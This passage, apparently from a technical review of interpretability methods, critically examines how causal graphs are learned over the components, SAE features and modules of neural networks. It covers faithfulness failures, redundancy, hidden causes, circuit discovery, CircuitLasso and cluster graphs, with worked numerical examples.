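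Ablation can also miss the arrow from A to C. Raising A by 2 raises B by 2, and their effects on C cancel. The direct effect of A on C appears only if the experimenter holds B fixed while changing A.

Exact cancellation would almost never happen if the weights were random, but training does not pick them at random. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) restates the theorem behind the random case and adds that deterministic variables often break faithfulness in practice. A near-cancellation can also mislead a test. If the weight from B to C is −0.95 instead of −1, and A, U and the noise all have variance 1, A and C have a correlation of about 0.04. In a standard test at the 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.06 to be significant with 1,000 recordings, but only about 0.02 with 10,000. According to *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order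 Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026), failures due to limited samples can be quite common. They matter less here than in biology because more recordings are easy to collect from a network.

More data doesn't help detect some other relationships. Suppose X and Y are independent, each active half the time, and Z is active when exactly one of them is. Z is then active half the time whether or not X is active, and the same holds for Y. PC deletes every edge, and linear regression finds no effect. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) discusses a noisy version of this case, in which the link to Z appears only when a method tests X and Y together. Even then, any of the three variables could be the effect of the other two, though in a network the effect has to be the variable computed last.

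### Redundant components

Ablating one component at a time misses causal edges when either of two active components is enough to produce an effect. Suppose A and B are both active on a prompt, and C is active whenever at least one of them is. Ablating A or B alone has no effect on C, but ablating both switches C off. The causal graph needs arrows from both A and B to C, because each would control C if the other were off.

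The table compares this with two other rules. Each effect is the drop in C's activity, which starts at 1.

| Rule for C | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Joint effect minus sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in GPT-2 small for pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers. They found both positive and negative values, so adding single effects does not reliably predict joint ones. They intervened by patching activations. For example, they ran "The technician told the customer that she" with activations from the same sentence ending in "he", and measured how the balance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations shifted.

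They then looked for the set of components with the largest joint effect. Trying every set is impractical, since there are about 1.5 billion ways to choose 7 of the 72 heads in DistilGPT2, the smallest model they tested. They gave each component a number between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps its original activation, 1 replaces it, and values in between mix the original and the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once. A penalty that grows during the search pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1, and the method selects the components that end above 0.5.

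On the WinoGender gender bias dataset, the method chose 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium and reached a joint effect of 0.203 in under 2 minutes. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, reached 0.208 but took about 6 hours in total. Choosing the heads with the largest single effects gave 0.191, so interactions between heads made little difference. They made more difference in Llama-3.2-1B, where the method scored 2.449 with 40% of the heads and the ranking by single effects scored 0.366. With 10% of the heads, however, the ranking scored 0.450 and the method 0.366.

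The result is a set of components for one behaviour, with no arrows between them. It also depends on which components the method can select from. When Yan and colleagues put heads and individual MLP neurons in the same pool, the method selected almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. They had to treat each layer's neurons as one component to get a mixture of heads and neurons.

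A full search for joint effects between components would be even larger. Bleher counts on the order of 3ᴺ possible links between groups drawn from N neurons, or about 3.5 billion for 20 neurons. To avoid searching them all, he builds larger groups out of smaller ones and accepts a link from A and B together to C only if each has its own link to C. This misses pairs whose members show no effect alone, such as perfectly redundant ones. Greedy search has the same weakness, because neither member appears useful when added first.

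Researchers can also use recordings to decide which pairs to ablate. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) plants redundant pairs in a synthetic test with 24 components. Each experiment ablates 56 of the 276 possible pairs, choosing 40% of them for similar wiring, 25% for correlated activity, 20% for large single effects and 15% at random. Correlation is a sensible guide to redundancy because components that do the same job are often active together.

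### Hidden causes and correlated text

A graph over all of a network's neurons and heads leaves out little besides the input, but a graph over SAE features leaves out much more. The part of the activations that the SAE misses still travels through the residual stream, where it can affect many later features. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a substantial amount of this "dark matter". It also cites evidence that SAEs merge correlated features, so one node may represent two things.

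Suppose a signal that the analysis missed, with variance 1, feeds feature F in layer 5 and feature G in layer 8, and each feature also has independent noise with variance 1. F and G then have a correlation of 0.5. The best linear prediction of G from F has a weight of 0.5, so a regression method draws F → G. According to this graph, raising F by 2 should raise G by 1, but it actually has no effect on G.

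A larger SAE would miss less, but there is no obvious size at which to stop. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which about a third of a larger SAE's features were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Another option is to compute the exact error by subtracting the SAE's output from the true activations, then add it to the graph as a node. This removes one hidden cause, but the new node is a long list of numbers with no interpretation, and much of the influence between features may pass through it.

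The text is also a common cause. "Salt" and "pepper" often appear together, so features for the two words will be correlated even if they are in the same layer and cannot affect each other. If they are in different layers, the same correlation looks like a causal edge.

The usual way to control for a common cause is to compare cases in which it has the same value. Here the common cause is the whole input, and fixing it fixes the value of every component, which leaves no variation to compare. With recordings alone, the alternative is to leave the input out of the analysis, which makes it a hidden common cause.

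More varied text helps to some extent. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which are impossible to separate in data where they always change together. Adding text in which only one changes makes them separable. Interventions help more, because they can change F without changing the text.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual comparison

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about networks into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level is not enough for a claim at the next. Applied to an arrow from A to C, the levels are:

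| Level | Procedure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Record A and C on many prompts | A helps to predict C | Whether A affects C |
| Intervention | Set A to another value on many prompts | This change affects C on average | Whether C needs A, and whether other prompts give the same result |
| Counterfactual comparison | Rerun one prompt with A changed | A made a difference on this prompt | Whether A matters on other prompts |

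The main example is refusal. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, that layer contains information about refusal. An earlier layer might still cause both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. That does not make it *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes may also be enough to produce a refusal, and the effect may disappear on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

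*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons using evidence from the first two levels. One score measures how much a neuron's activity reveals about the prompt type, and the other measures how much ablating the neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer. The rankings can disagree because only the second score involves changing the model.

The difference between the second and third levels matters when effects vary across prompts. If raising A raises C by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, and a graph based on averages has no arrow from A to C. Running each prompt twice, with and without raising A, reveals an effect on every prompt.

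We can check a counterfactual claim about one component and one value by rerunning the network exactly, with only that value changed. In most sciences, nobody can repeat an event this way. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but that seems too pessimistic for claims this narrow.

Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out what a model would have done if it had not treated a request as harmful, a researcher has to decide which activations represent harmfulness, what to replace them with and what else to hold fixed. A successful patch does not show that these choices were right. Lin and Liu describe a case in which patching the direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the output as expected, but activating an orthogonal direction had the same effect.

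Replacement values are also a problem, because setting a neuron to zero can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Bleher avoids this by changing the input until the chosen neurons become less active, then checking which other neurons changed. But changing the input also affects everything that comes before the chosen neurons. In a small hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, his method produced arrows in both directions between first-layer neurons and the later neurons that depend on them. The backward arrows show only that the neurons change together, since the later neurons cannot affect the earlier ones.

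Published claims often go further than their evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They report the same for another 30, but the raters saw only basic details of those papers, such as titles and abstracts, so that result is weak evidence about the full texts.

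### Graphs built on approximate assumptions

A learned graph can still be useful despite these problems. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, accept that the usual assumptions hold only approximately and defend their graphs as maps of the strongest dependencies. A broken assumption also does not always lead to a wrong graph. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) constructs a case where faithfulness fails but the algorithm still gets the right answer, because it never runs the one test that would mislead it.

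Some researchers go further and argue that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they help with practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task may not carry over to another. Two graphs can predict a model's behaviour equally well on familiar text but make different predictions for new text or after an ablation. In the example with F and G, the false arrow predicts G well until someone changes F.

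Researchers need to check the arrows by experiment, but a graph learned from recordings can reduce the number of experiments. If the graph keeps 500 of the 70,656 possible arrows between the heads of GPT-2 medium, researchers can test those 500 and a random sample of the rest. They can use the sample to estimate how many arrows the graph missed, as long as the experiments can detect them. Testing one head at a time would overlook redundant pairs.

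Some of these problems also become less serious when the nodes are groups. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that exact or nearly exact relationships inside a group can break faithfulness among its members without breaking it between groups. If Y = 2X, merging X and Y gives a correct arrow from the group to Z, whichever of the two is Z's parent. But as with neurons A and B earlier, the merged graph cannot predict the effect of ablating only one of them.

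## Learning causal graphs over single components

Most published graphs of a network's internals have single components as nodes, and most of them come from circuit discovery, not causal discovery. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components that produces one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". *Query Circuits* (2025) uses attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, with an edge wherever an earlier node's output feeds into a later node.

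### Circuit discovery by intervention

ACDC, an automated method from 2023, starts with all of these edges and patches them to find which ones matter. Patching an edge gives the later component an activation saved from another input, while the rest of the network still receives the original activation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how ACDC repeatedly removes the edges with the smallest effect on the model's output. Yin and colleagues compare this with the PC algorithm, which also starts from a full graph and deletes edges.

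| | PC algorithm | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | an edge between every pair | every edge the architecture allows |
| Test | conditional independence in recordings | effect on the output of patching the edge |
| Reason to delete an edge | the two variables are independent given some others | the output barely changes |
| Source of directions | colliders | order of computation |

PC tests for direct dependence between two variables, regardless of what that dependence affects. ACDC removes an edge between two heads if doing so doesn't change the chosen output, even when one head strongly affects the other. ACDC's graph therefore describes one behaviour rather than the whole network.

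The two algorithms also treat redundant components differently. If two components carry identical information, PC can delete both of their edges. ACDC keeps one, because it leaves deleted edges out of later tests, and once one of the two is gone, the other becomes essential. The order of the tests determines which edge it keeps.

ACDC needs a separate intervention for each edge, and the number of candidate edges grows with the square of the number of components. Testing each of the 70,656 possible edges between the heads of GPT-2 medium on 100 prompts would take about 7 million runs. If the components are SAE features, with 32,768 per layer, there are more than a billion possible edges between two adjacent layers.

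Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the formula

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

where a is a component's activation, a_clean and a_patch are its values on the original and the other input, and m is a measure of the output, with the gradient taken on the original run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges.

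The estimate can be wrong if the effect is not linear. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1) and the patch changes a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A variant called EAP-ig (for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two values of a. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 1 at seven and 0 at three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

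Marks and colleagues used these approximations to find circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. On subject-verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are SAE errors, each of which is a long vector rather than a single value. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

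Searching over nodes instead of edges also reduces the computing resources needed. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that this uses 3 to 11 times less memory. But finding which components matter does not show which of them affect each other.

### Regression in place of intervention

Yin and colleagues dispense with interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, learns a graph from recordings in four steps:

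1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record each component's activation, averaged over the tokens.
2. Put the components in the order of computation, with attention before the MLP in each layer.
3. Predict each component from all the earlier ones, using linear regression with an L1 penalty (known as the lasso).
4. Draw an arrow for each weight that is not zero.

The regressions together minimise

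‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁, subject to A[i, j] = 0 whenever i ≥ j

H has a row for each component and a column for each prompt. A[i, j] is the block of weights from the components at location i (such as the attention output of layer 3) to those at location j. The constraint makes A block upper triangular, so a component can receive arrows only from earlier locations. With three locations of two neurons each, A has 36 entries, and the constraint sets all but 12 of them to zero.

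This is essentially the NOTEARS objective, with a fixed pattern of zeros in place of the acyclicity condition. The zeros rule out cycles, so the problem splits into separate convex regressions, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. In the chain A → B → C from the background section, regressing C on A and B gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1 if we ignore the penalty. CircuitLasso would therefore omit the arrow from A to C and direct the other two correctly, whereas PC would leave the chain undirected.

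Exact copies remain a problem. Before fitting, Yin and colleagues scale all predictors to the same length, which turns X and Y = 2X into identical columns. If both come before Z, the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them, so the method may draw an arrow to Z from X, from Y or from both.

They treat the error term as the part of the computation that a linear formula misses, because activations are deterministic. They also say that the weights are not exact causal effects and should be used only to rank the arrows.

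### How accurate the learned graphs are

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-ig on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. They also tested a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso.

| Method | Mean SHD | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 |
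| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. The speed advantage shrinks as researchers record more locations, because the time the regression takes grows with the square of the number of locations. EAP-ig spends most of its extra time running the model forwards and backwards, which takes about the same time however many locations they record.

All the methods' accuracy looks less impressive compared with that of an empty graph. The 16 synthetic tasks have 3.3 true arrows on average, so a graph with no arrows would have a mean SHD of 3.3. CircuitLasso scored 2.4, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1.

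Missed arrows made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-ig's and 72% of EAP's. On average, CircuitLasso found 40% of a task's true arrows and EAP-ig found 49%. Nine of the tasks have only two true arrows, and CircuitLasso found one of the two in seven of these tasks and neither in the other two. On one task with eight true arrows, it found two and added five false ones, for an SHD of 11, while a graph with no arrows would have had an SHD of 8.

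The 17th task is more realistic and comes from research on how GPT-2 works out which person in a sentence received something. The reported averages imply that EAP, the least accurate method overall, did best on this task, with an SHD of about 12 compared with about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig.

### A graph of features for grammar

Regression is most attractive for SAE features, since testing a billion edges by intervention is infeasible. Yin and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer, and regressed the linguists' labels on the last layer's features. They then picked important features in the last layer and traced edges backwards from them.

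Many of the arrows connect features for the same concept. One path follows words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12, narrowing to "himself" along the way. The residual stream passes information from layer to layer unchanged, so a concept would persist like this even if no layer processed it.

Other arrows are harder to interpret. An arrow from "hunger/thirst" in layer 9 to "eat" in layer 10 looks sensible, but another runs from an eating feature in layer 8 to the hunger feature in layer 9. Yin and colleagues call this second direction anti-causal, since people get hungry before they eat. The arrow could still be correct for the network, which may use a mention of a meal as evidence that someone was hungry.

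They regard an arrow from "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 to "-self" in layer 12 as spurious, and suggest that it arose because the two often appear in the same sentence, as in "He said that himself was hungry." GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activity on "hungry" cannot affect a feature on the earlier token "himself". Averaging over the tokens hides this order, so the regression can produce an arrow that the architecture rules out.

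It is also unclear how much these graphs explain about grammar. The regression on the last layer's features classified 72.8% of new sentences correctly, and still managed 69.1% with a penalty strong enough to remove almost all the weights. Because the regression was trained to predict the linguists' judgments, it shows which features help predict those judgments, not how GPT-2 itself handles grammar.

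Yin and colleagues checked the features by ablating them in GPT-2 and got results comparable to those of an intervention-based method. They removed individual arrows only in the linear model, which shows which arrows matter to the regression but not whether GPT-2 has the same connections.

Results were better on a practical task, predicting people's professions from their biographies after training on data in which profession and gender always went together. The researchers ranked SAE features by regression, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8% to 81.5% and took 107 seconds. An intervention-based method from Marks and colleagues reached 77.1% and took 908 seconds. But all the features came from one layer and no arrows connected them, so the result supports the feature ranking, not the graph.

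### Arrows between features in the same layer

CircuitLasso takes the direction of every arrow from layer order. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, could not use layer order because all their features come from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. They trained a separate SAE with 256 features for each of three reasoning benchmarks, using 300 questions per benchmark and averaging the activations over each question's tokens. They then learned a graph for each benchmark over its 64 most frequently active features.

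They describe the graph learner as DAGMA-style, although the acyclicity formula they give is the one from NOTEARS. The learned graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows. Fitting 4,032 possible weights to 300 examples can easily pick up chance patterns, particularly since they used the same examples for the evaluation.

To test a graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measured the average change in its children. They compared the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows with 20 random features:

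score = average of min(effect of chosen feature / effect of random feature, 10)

A score of 1 means that the chosen features have no more effect than random ones. Over three benchmarks and five random seeds, features chosen using the graphs scored 5.65, compared with 3.38 for those whose activity varies most, 2.48 for the most active, and 1.03 for features chosen at random. Without the acyclicity penalty, the graphs' score fell to 4.2.

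However, the formula shows that they calculated the effects from the learned graph without running GPT-2 again. Zeroing feature i changes the prediction for its child j by i's activity times the weight W_ij. The score is therefore high if active features have large weights, whether or not those weights are right.

The comparison with random features is also a problem because many of them have no outgoing arrows and so no effect in the graph. The formula replaces an effect of 0 with 0.001, so any chosen feature with an effect above 0.01 then gets the maximum ratio of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reached this maximum, and suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows. The highest score, 5.77, came from a benchmark for which they report prompt lengths near zero, because its context is stored separately. This makes it doubtful that a high score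 has much to do with reasoning.

Running GPT-2 could not confirm these arrows directly either. An SAE computes all the features of a layer at once from the same activations, so none of them is an input to another. Changing a feature in layer 12 can affect layer 13, but not the other features in layer 12. An arrow between two features in the same layer can at most summarise a statistical relationship, such as one that arises because both depend on the same earlier component.

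The direction of such an arrow may reflect only the scale of the features. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring the penalties, the total squared error is 4 if the arrow runs from the first to the second and 4.75 if it runs the other way, so the method picks the first direction. If we multiply the first feature by 4, its variance becomes 16, and the method reverses the arrow although nothing in the network has changed. Yin and colleagues note that CircuitLasso avoids this problem because the layer order fixes the directions in advance.

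### Concepts that follow one another in text

The order of the tokens offers another source of direction. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn features and arrows together. Their approach comes from causal representation learning, which looks for hidden variables and the causal graph between them at the same time. They assume that a layer's activations are a linear mixture of hidden concepts, z, which follow the equation

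z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + M z_t + noise

Here t is the token position. B_τ contains the effects of concepts on concepts τ tokens later, and M contains the effects between concepts at the same token. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, the size of the noise, and the absolute values of the weights in B and M.

The first version of the paper stated that, under certain conditions, the data determine the concepts and the graph up to relabelling and rescaling. In the final version, Song and colleagues explain that a linear model cannot meet one of those conditions. Their new theorem gives a weaker guarantee, under which the data generally leave the concepts mixed together in an unknown way. Recovering them individually requires a further assumption, for example that each concept either affects nothing else at the same token or affects at least one concept that no other concept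 affects.

The final version also fixes an order among the concepts at each token, so that M cannot contain cycles. This means that convention determines the direction of arrows between concepts at the same token. Both versions give the same examples of arrows found in a real model.

In a simulation with three concepts, the method recovered both B and M closely. In larger simulations with up to 1,024 concepts, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Of two earlier methods, one ran out of memory above 200 concepts and the other failed above 16. But the correlation doesn't measure how well the method recovered the arrows, so the larger simulations provide little evidence about whether the graph was right.

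Song and colleagues next looked for known patterns in real text. In American legal documents, for instance, "APPEALS" near the beginning is often followed by "AFFIRMED" at the end. They divided the weight of the strongest relevant arrow by the standard deviation of all the weights:

| Text | Regression on ordinary SAE features | Joint learning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
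| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The differences are large, but the measure favours sparse graphs. If a penalty pushes nearly all the weights towards zero, their standard deviation is small and any remaining weight is large relative to it. A fairer comparison would apply the same penalty to the regression on SAE features.

They trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160m, with 3,072 concepts and effects reaching up to 20 tokens ahead. One arrow runs from adjectives of nationality, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. Another runs from official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny", with a weight of 0.99. An arrow within a single token connects months to full dates, with a weight of only 0.02.

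These relationships are plausible, but Song and colleagues did not test them by intervention, and the arrows between tokens have the same problem as those in Causal Concept Graphs. When a transformer reads a fixed text, a layer's activity at a later token depends on earlier tokens only through the layers below, so changing a concept at "Japanese" in one layer cannot change that layer's activity at the next word. The arrow describes which concepts tend to follow which in the text, as represented in that layer, rather than the mechanism that connects the two words.

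### From a graph to modules

Even with a correct graph over components, researchers would still need to work out which components form a module. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 arrows might contain 20 groups that each do one job, or no such groups. Clustering could group nodes with similar parents and similar children, which matches the definition of a module by shared causes and effects. Adding up the arrows between groups would then suggest how the modules influence one another.

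Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a graph learned by causal discovery. Shilov and colleagues clustered a graph of neurons, but its links have no direction. They suggest that one community, which copies names from the prompt, may work with induction heads, but they did not test this.

Researchers who study circuits do group nodes, usually by hand, into what they call supernodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of this work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, come closer to the definition by causes and effects. For each important MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they estimate from gradients how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next words. They compare two neurons on both counts and combine the similarities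 as

2 · s_in · s_out / (s_in + s_out)

with negative values set to zero. This harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. The earlier test case had two neurons, A and B, that read the same input but feed different outputs. Their similarities are 1 and 0, so the combined score is 0 and the method has no reason to group them.

Arora and colleagues average over prompts, then apply spectral clustering with a number of groups they choose. They used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier manual research had found that models answer these by first recalling the state and then its capital. The groups found by clustering included ones for Texas, for capitals and for answering "Austin".

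The groups were not sharply separated, however. On a scale from −1 to 1 that compares each neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, the clustering scored 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16. Standard k-means scored lower, at 0.02 and −0.06. The clustering also ignores the graph's edges, grouping neurons by how similar their roles are in answering a prompt.

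Clustering the output of CircuitLasso would be difficult because missed arrows can make similar components look different. Suppose two components have exactly the same parents, and the method finds each arrow with a probability of 40%, independently of the others. It finds both arrows from a given parent 16% of the time and at least one of them 64% of the time, so the two components would appear to share only about a quarter of their parents. The L1 penalty can make this worse. Members of a module are often correlated, and the lasso tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, so two components that do the same job could end up with entirely different children.

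Looking for groups from the start may therefore work better than clustering a finished graph. The theory from Song and colleagues also suggests this. If the arrows within a token stay inside separate groups of concepts, and the other conditions hold, the data can determine the groups even when they cannot determine the individual concepts.

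## Causal graphs over groups of components

Grouping components greatly reduces the number of possible arrows in a causal graph. Twenty groups of attention heads in GPT-2 medium have 380 possible arrows between them, compared with 70,656 between individual heads.

A cluster graph is a causal graph whose nodes are groups of variables. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) draws an arrow from one group to another whenever at least one member of the first directly affects at least one member of the second. Two groups of 50 attention heads are therefore connected even if only one head in the first directly affects one head in the second. A missing arrow is more informative, because it means no member of the first group directly affects any member of the second.

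The equations behind such a graph form a vector-valued structural causal model. Each group G has one equation,

X_G = f_G(parents of G, ε_G)

where X_G is the list of its members' activations and ε_G is a list of noise terms, one per member. The noise terms of different groups must be independent of each other, but those within a group need not be. The model leaves open how the members of a group affect one another, so they can copy each other, share a hidden cause or even form a loop.

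Many methods for learning cluster graphs take the groups as given and learn only the arrows between them. They would suit someone who already has candidate modules, for example from clustering neurons by activity. Learning the groups as well is much harder, because changing the groups also changes which arrows are correct.

### Finding arrows between known groups

The simplest approach is to average the activity of each group and run an ordinary method, such as the PC algorithm, on the averages. However, averaging can hide a causal influence. Suppose A influences two neurons in the same group, with B₁ = A + noise and B₂ = −A + noise. The average of B₁ and B₂ contains only noise, so it is independent of A, and PC finds no arrow from A to the group. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* gives the general case. If A has weights α and β on the two neurons,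 its influence cancels in the combination −βB₁ + αB₂. With weights of 1 and −1, this combination is B₁ + B₂, which is twice the average.

Averaging can also create a false arrow. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are independent, and two later neurons, C and D, each equal B₁ + 2B₂ plus their own noise. If B₁, B₂ and the noise terms all have variance 1, C and D are independent given B₁ and B₂, but have a correlation of 0.33 given only the average of B₁ and B₂, so PC would connect them.

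A common alternative to the average is the first principal component, the weighted sum of a group's members that varies most. It misses an influence that runs through a direction with lower variance. For example, if B₁ and B₂ are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1, and only B₂ affects C, then the first principal component is B₁ and the link to C is lost.

Canonical correlation analysis chooses the weighted sums that correlate most strongly with other groups. In the first example it would choose B₁ − B₂, which has a correlation of 0.82 with A. But if each group gets only one weighted sum, the sum that best detects a link to one group can miss a link to another.

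Another method is to learn a graph over single components and then choose the direction between two groups by taking the majority direction of the arrows between them. This takes many more tests, and the result can be misleading. If two modules influence each other, a majority vote keeps only one direction.

Finally, a test can compare whole groups directly, for example by correlating every member of one group with every member of the other and combining the results.

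| Method | What it compares | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | one average per group | opposite effects cancel |
| First principal component | the weighted sum that varies most | the influence runs through a quieter direction |
| Canonical correlation | the sums that correlate most across groups | one sum may not suit every other group |
| Single components, then a vote | every pair of components | many tests, and conflicting directions |
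| Direct test | all members at once | weak for large groups and few recordings |

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables* compares all of these methods, except canonical correlation, on simulated linear systems. Averaging became less accurate as positive and negative effects became closer to equally common. Using the first principal component produced more false arrows as the connections between groups became denser. Voting found more arrows than the direct test, but a larger share of them were false, and it took much longer.

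Because direct tests need a lot of data when groups are large, the same work proposes a compromise called Adag:

1. Summarise each group by its first principal component.
2. Run PC on the summaries.
3. Use direct tests on the full groups to check each independence that PC found.
4. If the tests confirm too few of them, add another principal component to every group and repeat.

The check in step 3 can detect an erased influence, such as the one from A to B₁ and B₂, but detecting a false arrow requires a second score that checks dependences. A weak direct test can also miss a real dependence and so wrongly confirm an independence.

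On simulated climate data with three groups of 49 variables and only 200 time points, 85% of the arrows Adag found were correct, compared with 66% for direct tests alone. Both found nearly all the true arrows. With more data, direct tests did better than Adag unless the share of independences to confirm was raised from 70% to 90%. Since it is easy to record more data from a neural network, direct tests may be the better choice there.

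A summary of each group can be enough to find a causal arrow between groups but too coarse to predict the effect of an intervention. For instance, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which affect heart disease differently, so raising the total can raise or lower the risk, depending on which kind increases. Causal abstraction deals with whether a summary also predicts the effects of interventions.

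### Intervening on whole groups

In *Group Interventions on Deep Networks for Causal Discovery in Subsystems*, Ahmad, Denzler and Shadaydeh (2025) use interventions to find causal arrows between known groups of time series. They train a neural network to forecast all the series at once, such as temperature, sunlight and plant growth. To test whether one group affects another, they replace the first group with knockoffs, which are artificial series with similar statistical properties but no correlation with the originals. If this changes the distribution of forecast errors for any series in the second group, they draw an arrow from the first group to the second.

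In simulated brain scans with ten nodes in two groups, this method found the correct direction in 56% of cases, the reverse in 17%, both directions in 21% and neither in 6%. An earlier method called Trace found the correct direction in 50% of cases and the reverse in 39%. The newer method also did well on simpler simulated data with two groups, but every score in that comparison is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, which suggests that each was calculated from very few cases.

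The neural network here only models the time series. The knockoffs replace its inputs, and the arrows describe the climate or the brain, not the network's hidden units. A similar experiment could work inside a network if researchers replaced the activations of a whole module with knockoffs and measured how the other modules changed. Knockoffs preserve the correlations within a group, so they should produce fewer unrealistic combinations of activity than setting every member to zero.

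### Groupings that create cycles

When the groups are unknown, a method has to avoid groupings that turn an acyclic graph into a cyclic one. In *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026) call a grouping a coarsening if its quotient graph has no cycles. The quotient graph merges each group into one node and keeps only the arrows between different groups.

If the variables in the chain A → B → C → D are grouped as {A, B} and {C, D}, the only arrow between the groups comes from B → C, so the quotient graph is {A, B} → {C, D}. If they are grouped as {A, C} and {B, D}, the quotient graph has a cycle even though the chain has none, because A → B leads from the first group to the second and B → C leads back. Of the 15 ways to group four variables, only the 8 in which every group consists of consecutive variables are coarsenings of this chain.

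Grouping neurons into modules can also create a cycle in a feedforward network. Suppose one module has a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 3, and a second module has a neuron in layer 2. If the layer 1 neuron feeds the layer 2 neuron, which feeds the layer 3 neuron, then each module affects the other. The cycle appears because the grouping ignores the order in which the neurons act.

Modules that span several layers are plausible. The six neurons that make a model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an" are in six different layers, and ULCMOD forms its modules from neurons in all layers. The more densely connected a network is, the harder it is to avoid cycles between such modules. If every component affected every component in later layers, a module with members in layers 1 and 3 would have to include all of layer 2 to avoid a cycle.

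### Learning groups from interventions

Madaleno and colleagues learn groups by comparing how variables respond to a set of interventions. An intervention reaches its target and everything downstream of it, and two variables belong to the same group if exactly the same interventions reach them.

Suppose we have data from experiments on A and C in the chain above. The experiment on A reaches all four variables, and the experiment on C reaches only C and D, so the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. Groups formed this way can never create a cycle, because any intervention that reaches a variable also reaches everything downstream. The set of interventions that reach a variable can therefore only stay the same or grow along an arrow.

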